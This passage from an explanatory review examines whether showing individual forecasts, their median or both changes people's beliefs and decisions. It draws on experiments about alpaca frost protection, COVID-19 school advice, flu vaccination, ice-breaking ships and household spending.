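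Readers who don't know the forecasters' track records, have no outside knowledge and can't tell the forecasters apart have little reason to expect to beat the average, so they should copy it when asked for a single best guess. The individual forecasts are more useful to them for judging how wide the range of outcomes is, or how likely the wind is to pass 50 miles per hour. A publisher that wants readers' best guesses to beat the average should print each forecaster's recent error beside that forecaster's line.

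## Whether the choice of display changes decisions

People use a forecast to make a decision by comparing it with a limit. A hospital opens extra beds if admissions look likely to pass a certain number, and a school closes if enough snow seems likely to fall. Two displays can leave readers with different beliefs but the same decision if both beliefs fall on the same side of the limit. When the beliefs are close to the limit, a small difference between them can change the decision.

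The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which people saw ten epidemic forecasts, the median of the ten, or both, and then advised a family what to do. Other experiments asked people to protect alpacas from frost or to ship vegetables through ice, and one tracked real households' spending. This evidence is less direct because none of them compared decisions based on an average with decisions based on the individual forecasts that went into it.

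### When the mean and the median favour different choices

Sarma and colleagues gave people a decision with a limit that they could calculate. Participants imagined working for the Red Cross in Peru, where alpacas may die if the night temperature falls below 32°F (0°C). Sending blankets costs $1,000. Sending nothing is free on a mild night but costs $5,000 on a freezing one. If the chance of freezing is p, sending nothing costs 5,000p dollars on average, so blankets are at least as good a choice when:

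5,000p ≥ 1,000, which means p ≥ 0.2

With a single forecast, that settles the matter. But suppose three forecasters put the chance of freezing at 0.10, 0.15 and 0.40.

| Figure the reader acts on | Chance of freezing | Average cost of sending nothing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 0.10 | $500 | Send nothing |
| Median | 0.15 | $750 | Send nothing |
| Mean | 0.217 | $1,083 | Send blankets |
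| Worst case | 0.40 | $2,000 | Send blankets |

Readers would send blankets if the publisher printed only the mean, but nothing if it printed only the median. Either way, they would not know that the decision depended on one forecaster.

The mean is the right summary for someone who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right, because that person's expected cost is the average of $500, $750 and $2,000, which is $1,083. If the 0.40 forecast came from a software error, though, the median would give the right answer.

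Some decision theorists reject averaging and recommend the maximin rule, which means choosing the action whose worst expected result is least bad. A more flexible rule, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed, mixes the two extremes. If w is the weight on the worst case, the reader acts on:

w × worst case + (1 − w) × best case

In the example, this is 0.10 + 0.30w, where w is the weight the reader gives the worst forecast, so the reader sends blankets if w is at least one-third. Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to estimate w from people's decisions.

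### Ten COVID-19 forecasts, their median, or both

In *Visual Displays for Communicating Multiple Uncertain Forecasts* (*Decision*, 2025), Yang, Wong-Parodi and Fischhoff tested the choice of display that the CDC faces when it publishes epidemic forecasts. In April 2021, they asked 309 American adults to advise hypothetical friends on whether to send their unvaccinated child back to school. The friends' limit was 300 new COVID-19 cases per 100,000 people.

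One group saw real forecasts from ten research teams, each with its own 50% and 95% intervals. Another group saw only the median forecast with its intervals, and a third saw both displays. Participants gave a range they thought had a 95% chance of containing the next week's figure, then gave their advice. The first two groups then saw the display they had not seen as well, and answered again.

| Display | Average width of range | Average midpoint | Thought cases would exceed 300 | Advised a return to school |
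|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten forecasts | 413.5 | 385.0 | 78.8% | 37.5% |
| Median forecast | 255.7 | 331.0 | 67.3% | 49.0% |
| Both from the start | 304.8 | 343.8 | 64.4% | 55.4% |
| Ten forecasts, then both | 295.5 | 331.2 | 78.8% | 36.5% |
| Median forecast, then both | 402.8 | 381.6 | 67.3% | 47.1% |

The ten forecasts had similar lower limits, but two of them, including the one from the Karlen-pypm model, extended much higher than the rest. People who saw all ten gave ranges 158 cases wider, on average, than people who saw only the median, and fewer of them advised sending the child to school.

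Whether the ranges differed significantly in width depends on the test. A comparison of the averages showed a difference among the three groups (p = 0.012), but a test based only on the rank order of answers showed almost none. A likely explanation is that a minority took the two high forecasts very seriously and gave very wide ranges, while most people gave similar ranges whatever they saw.

The advice also differed among the three groups (p = 0.033), but the largest gap was between people who saw the ten forecasts and people who saw both displays. The gap between people who saw the ten forecasts and people who saw only the median was 11.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −2 to 25, calculated from the counts). This leaves some doubt about whether individual forecasts make people more cautious than an average does. The researchers describe their hypotheses about these first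 answers as exploratory and had not preregistered them.

The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the group that saw the median first. The text gives 94 people, but the table lists 51 people as 49.0% of the group, which implies 104. The larger number is probably correct, because it brings the total to 309 and reproduces the published test result for the advice.

### After people had seen both displays

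Once everyone had seen both displays, the three groups' ranges did not differ significantly in width. Their midpoints had not differed significantly even at the start. Yang and colleagues conclude that the judgments converged, but the two groups that had started with one display nearly swapped average widths. Ranges shrank by an average of 118 cases among people who had started with the ten forecasts and grew by 147 among people who had started with the median. Each group seems to have reacted strongly to the display that was new to it.

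Their advice barely changed. The number who advised a return to school fell from 39 to 38 in the group that saw the ten forecasts first, and from 51 to 49 in the group that saw the median first. The three groups' final advice still differed (p = 0.025), although everyone had by then seen the same information. People may have wanted to stay consistent with their first recommendation. On a real website, someone who acts on the first chart may likewise not reconsider after seeing another.

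The advice also depended on more than the forecast. In every group, the two percentages in the table add up to more than 100, so at least 16% of people must have thought cases would exceed the friends' limit and still advised sending the child to school. These people may have had their own views about schools or misunderstood the limit. Either would make an effect of the display harder to detect.

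People who saw both displays from the start coped well with the extra information. On five-point scales, they rated the charts about as helpful as the other groups did and felt about as confident in their interpretation and advice.

### Sorting the forecasts

The two high forecasts seemed to explain the results, so Yang and colleagues ran a second study in April 2024 to see whether making them stand out would increase their influence. They showed the same ten forecasts to 316 people, this time as predictions of flu, and asked whether friends should vaccinate their child. The forecasts appeared in random order, sorted by the width of their ranges, or sorted by their best guesses. Everyone then also saw the median.

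| Order of the ten forecasts | Width of range at first | Midpoint at first | Width after seeing the median | Advised vaccination at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 657.2 | 583.2 | 513.2 | 91.5% |
| By width | 839.0 | 660.3 | 588.7 | 93.4% |
| By best guess | 712.4 | 595.0 | 541.1 | 98.1% |

Sorting by width made people's ranges wider (p = 0.027) and raised their midpoints (p < 0.001), although the researchers had expected sorting by best guess to raise the midpoints most. Sorting by width apparently drew attention to the outliers. After people saw the median, the differences among the groups were no longer significant.

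The order had no significant effect on advice, but more than 90% of people in every group recommended vaccination, which left little room for an effect. The study also had no group that saw the median first, so its results don't show whether individual forecasts make people more cautious than an average does.

Yang and colleagues advise publishers to show the individual forecasts and the median together by default, because readers may never click from one to the other. That concern is realistic, since a charge of one cent stopped many people from looking at a second forecast in the power-grid experiment by Matzen and colleagues. Yang and colleagues also cite research by Greis and colleagues in which people preferred to see individual weather forecasts and a summary side by side.

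However, the combined display also influences decisions. In the first study, the people who saw both displays from the start were the most willing to send the child to school. Nobody compared their advice with what happened next, so we can't tell from the study whether they gave better advice than the cautious group. The main argument for the combined display is that it shows readers both the average and the individual forecasts before they decide.

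### How much weight the worst forecast gets

Sarma and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with the alpaca problem. Participants first made 18 decisions from single forecasts, with feedback and a bonus that depended on their results. They then made 12 decisions from sets of forecasts, without feedback. The charts showed each forecast as a cumulative curve, which gives the chance that the night's temperature will fall to a given value or lower. A reader finds the chance of freezing by going up from 32°F to the curve and then across to the probability scale.

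In the first experiment, 80 people saw seven evenly spaced curves and 76 saw a p-box (probability box), which shows only the two outermost curves and the area between them. For the three forecasters who said 0.10, 0.15 and 0.40, a p-box would show a chance of freezing between 0.10 and 0.40, without showing that two of the three were near the bottom of that range. Supporters of p-boxes consider this an advantage, because readers who see every curve may mistake the most common forecast for the most likely one.

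The group that saw the p-box and the group that saw seven curves made similar decisions, giving the worst case average weights of about 77% and 74%. The researchers had expected people to average the seven curves, since many readers average by eye, as Padilla and colleagues found, and to rely mainly on one edge of the p-box. The strategies people described differed more than their decisions. With the p-box, 32 people said they mainly used the worst case and 13 said they used an average or median. With the seven curves, 20 said they used the worst case and 33 said they used an average, a median or the majority.

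The same people were not cautious enough with single forecasts, even though the 75% weight they gave the worst case sounds very cautious. On average, they became willing to send blankets only when the chance of freezing reached 0.31, well above the 0.2 at which sending them became worthwhile. One participant claimed to have always made the "most conservative and safe choice" but described sending blankets at about 40% or higher.

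These two tendencies partly cancelled out. For a p-box from 0.10 to 0.40, a weight of 77% on the upper end and 23% on the lower gives 0.33, just enough for the average participant to send blankets. Equal weights would give 0.25, and the same participant would send nothing, which would cost $1,250 on average, compared with $1,000 for sending blankets. The estimates also imply that the average participant would not have wasted blankets when the midpoint of a p-box was below 0.2, because the weighted figure would stay just under 0.31. Individuals varied, and the two tendencies might not offset each other in the same way in another setting.

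### A lone outlier

In the second experiment, 142 people saw 20 forecasts, 19 of them close together and one apart from the rest. When the lone forecast was the warmest, people based their decisions almost entirely on the cold cluster and gave the worst case, the coldest forecast, a weight of 86%. When the lone forecast was the coldest, they gave it a weight of 36%, about half what the worst case received when the forecasts were evenly spread.

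People therefore discounted a single pessimistic forecast, but most did not ignore it. They gave the worst case a weight of 36%, roughly twice what it would have been if they had averaged all 20 forecasts (about 19%) or only the 19 clustered ones (about 15%). A single optimistic forecast had no such influence, since people gave the worst case a weight of 86%, slightly above the 83% that would have resulted from ignoring that forecast.

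People who saw a lone cold forecast differed in how they used it, which the average doesn't show. Based on the model's estimates, about 39% of them gave the worst case less than 20% of the weight, so they probably ignored the outlier, while 31% gave it more than half. A publisher who shows every forecast can expect readers to disagree about how to treat an outlier.

Whether readers should discount the outlier depends on how independent the other 19 forecasters were, which the chart did not show. Readers of a p-box don't discount the outlier because they can't see that it is a single forecast.

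The first experiment's instructions accidentally described the forecasters as "equally reliable" to people who saw seven curves but only as "reliable" to people who saw the p-box. A third experiment, with 99 people, compared the two phrases and found practically no difference in the weight people gave the worst case. No group in the three experiments saw an average alone, so the results show how people resolve disagreement but not what they would have done without seeing it.

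### Experts and non-experts choose a ship

In *Designing Environmental Uncertainty Information for Experts and Non-Experts* (Mulder, Lickiss and colleagues, 2020), the display changed what participants thought possible but not their decisions. The 138 participants, 79 experts (academics or professional forecasters) and 59 non-experts, managed an imaginary company that shipped vegetables across an icy strait. A small ship cost £1,000 and could break ice up to one metre thick, while a large one cost £5,000 and could break thicker ice. If the small ship met ice more than a metre thick, spoiled vegetables cost another £8,000.

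Participants saw forecasts with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of ice thicker than a metre. Each forecast appeared as a sentence, a spaghetti plot of ten lines, a fan plot (a line chart with shaded bands) and a box plot. None of the charts in this analysis included a central line.

The number of sound decisions did not differ significantly among the four displays (p = 0.84). Experts averaged 1.81 sound decisions out of three and non-experts 1.67, but random guessing would have produced 1.5 on average. If participants were close to guessing, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of the display.

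The scoring also has a problem. Under the study's stated costs, the small ship averages 1,000 + 8,000p pounds, which equals the large ship's £5,000 when p is 50%. Mulder and colleagues give the break-even point as 56%, so they counted choosing the large ship at 50% as a mistake. A third of the decisions were at 50% and therefore had no wrong answer, so the experts' small advantage may partly reflect which ship they preferred when the average costs were equal.

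People also gave the thickest and thinnest ice they thought possible. The gap between the two was widest with the spaghetti plot, at 1.91 metres on average, compared with about 1.8 for the box plot and 1.7 for the fan plot. This may be partly because the spaghetti plot showed the most extreme lines, while the other two charts stopped at the 10th and 90th percentiles. Experts gave a wider range than non-experts, 1.84 metres compared with 1.57.

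In a later experiment with the same task, *Understanding representations of uncertainty, an eye-tracking study*, Mulder, Williams and colleagues (2023) recorded where 65 students looked while they chose a ship and estimated ice thickness. When a chart had a median line, the students looked closer to that line and less at the extremes, even when asked about the thickest possible ice. Mulder and colleagues recommend median lines only where extreme values matter less. A publisher who draws a heavy average line over faint individual forecasts may therefore lose some of the benefit of showing the outliers.

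### Telling households that economists disagree

*The Effect of Macroeconomic Uncertainty on Household Spending* (Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues, 2024) provides the evidence on real behaviour, from a survey of 10,248 households in the six largest euro-area countries. In September 2020, the researchers randomly gave some households information about professional forecasts of economic growth and gave others none. One group read that the average forecast for euro-area growth in 2021 was 5.6%, described as strong growth. Another read that the most optimistic and most pessimistic forecasts differed by 4.8 percentage points, described as a big difference. A third group read both facts, and a fourth read about disagreement among forecasts for their own country.

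Before and after the messages, households predicted growth in good and bad scenarios. The researchers used these answers to calculate the standard deviation of each household's own forecast, which was their measure of its uncertainty. On average, uncertainty fell after the message about disagreement, because most households had been even less sure than the economists. Before the messages, households' best and worst scenarios were 9.5 points apart on average, about twice the gap among the economists.

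Hearing the average forecast reduced uncertainty slightly more than hearing about the disagreement. For a household that started with a typical uncertainty of 1.5 points, the fitted equations imply a fall of about 0.34 points after the average, 0.28 after the disagreement and 0.52 after both, compared with hearing nothing. A more confident household that started at 0.5 points would instead have become more uncertain, by about 0.21 points after the average and 0.12 after the disagreement.

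Less uncertain households then spent more. The researchers estimate that one extra point of uncertainty cut monthly spending by 3.4% a month later and by 3.1% after four months, though the 95% confidence intervals run from about zero to nearly 7%. The extra point also made households 2.7 percentage points less likely to buy a holiday in the month after the survey. Given the spending estimates, the small difference between the two messages' effects on uncertainty would change a typical household's monthly spending by only about 0.2%.

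So telling people that forecasters disagree does not always make them more cautious. The effect depends on how much disagreement they had already imagined. But the households read sentences, not charts, and never saw an individual forecast. The researchers also designed the messages to change uncertainty and measure its effect on spending, not to compare ways of presenting a forecast. *Anchors aweigh*, published by the Bank of England, cites this experiment among studies of how uncertainty affects behaviour, but adds that little is known about the effects of communicating uncertainty itself.

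### Is extra caution a mistake?

Disagreement among forecasts can be a good reason for caution, even for someone who cares only about average costs. Suppose a family's limit is 300 cases and the average forecast is 250. If the possible outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50, the chance of exceeding the limit is 16%. If wider disagreement justifies a standard deviation of 100, the chance rises to 31%. Readers who see only the average will miss this increase.

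The same arithmetic can justify less caution. With an average forecast of 350, doubling the standard deviation lowers the chance of passing 300 from 84% to 69%. A reader who becomes more careful whenever forecasters disagree will therefore sometimes be wrong. In the school study, however, the extra spread came from two high forecasts, so people who found those forecasts credible had a reason to be more careful.

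Some of the reaction to visible disagreement is clearly an error. When Yang and colleagues sorted the same ten forecasts by width, the average midpoint was 77 cases higher than with a random order. The order of the forecasts doesn't affect how many people will fall ill, so at least one group of readers misjudged the evidence. People who became more cautious because an outlier happened to stand out would be making a similar mistake.

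The hardest case is a reader who understands the forecasts but dislikes disagreement itself. Suppose three forecasters all put the chance of freezing at 0.15 one night, and give 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25 on another. The mean is 0.15 both times, so a reader who minimizes average cost sends no blankets on either night. A reader who plans for the highest forecast sends them on the second night, which on average wastes $250 if the true chance is 0.15 and saves $250 if it is 0.25.

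Defenders of the cautious choice argue that having no reason to prefer one forecaster is different from knowing that all three are equally likely to be right. Sarma and colleagues describe an example from the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, in which a person can bet at even odds on three events. The average estimate gives each event a 50% chance, but the estimates are much less reliable for two of them. Gärdenfors and Sahlin argue that people would probably bet only on the event with the more reliable estimate, and critics of simple averaging don't consider that irrational.

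Someone who could not afford to lose $5,000 should send blankets at a chance below 0.2, whether or not the forecasters agree. Disagreement justifies extra caution only if the reader doubts that the average is a fair estimate of the chance. That doubt is reasonable for a new disease or an unprecedented storm, when nobody knows which forecasters to trust. It is harder to defend for someone who makes the same decision every night and can check how often it has frozen after similar forecasts.

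A reader who follows the strict worst-case rule will also tend to become more cautious as a publisher adds forecasts, even if most of the new ones are reassuring, because an added forecast can make the worst case worse but never better. With enough forecasters, one will nearly always predict a freeze. The participants who gave a lone cold forecast about a third of the weight avoided the extreme version of this problem.

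Disagreement among forecasts can also make people act too late. When the forecasts already justify evacuating, waiting for them to agree is more dangerous than leaving. Yang and colleagues cite a study by Demeritt and colleagues in which experts who saw sets of individual flood forecasts were more likely to "wait and see" before ordering an evacuation. Yang and colleagues also cite Witt and Clegg, who found that people were less likely to evacuate after watching animations of individual hurricane tracks.
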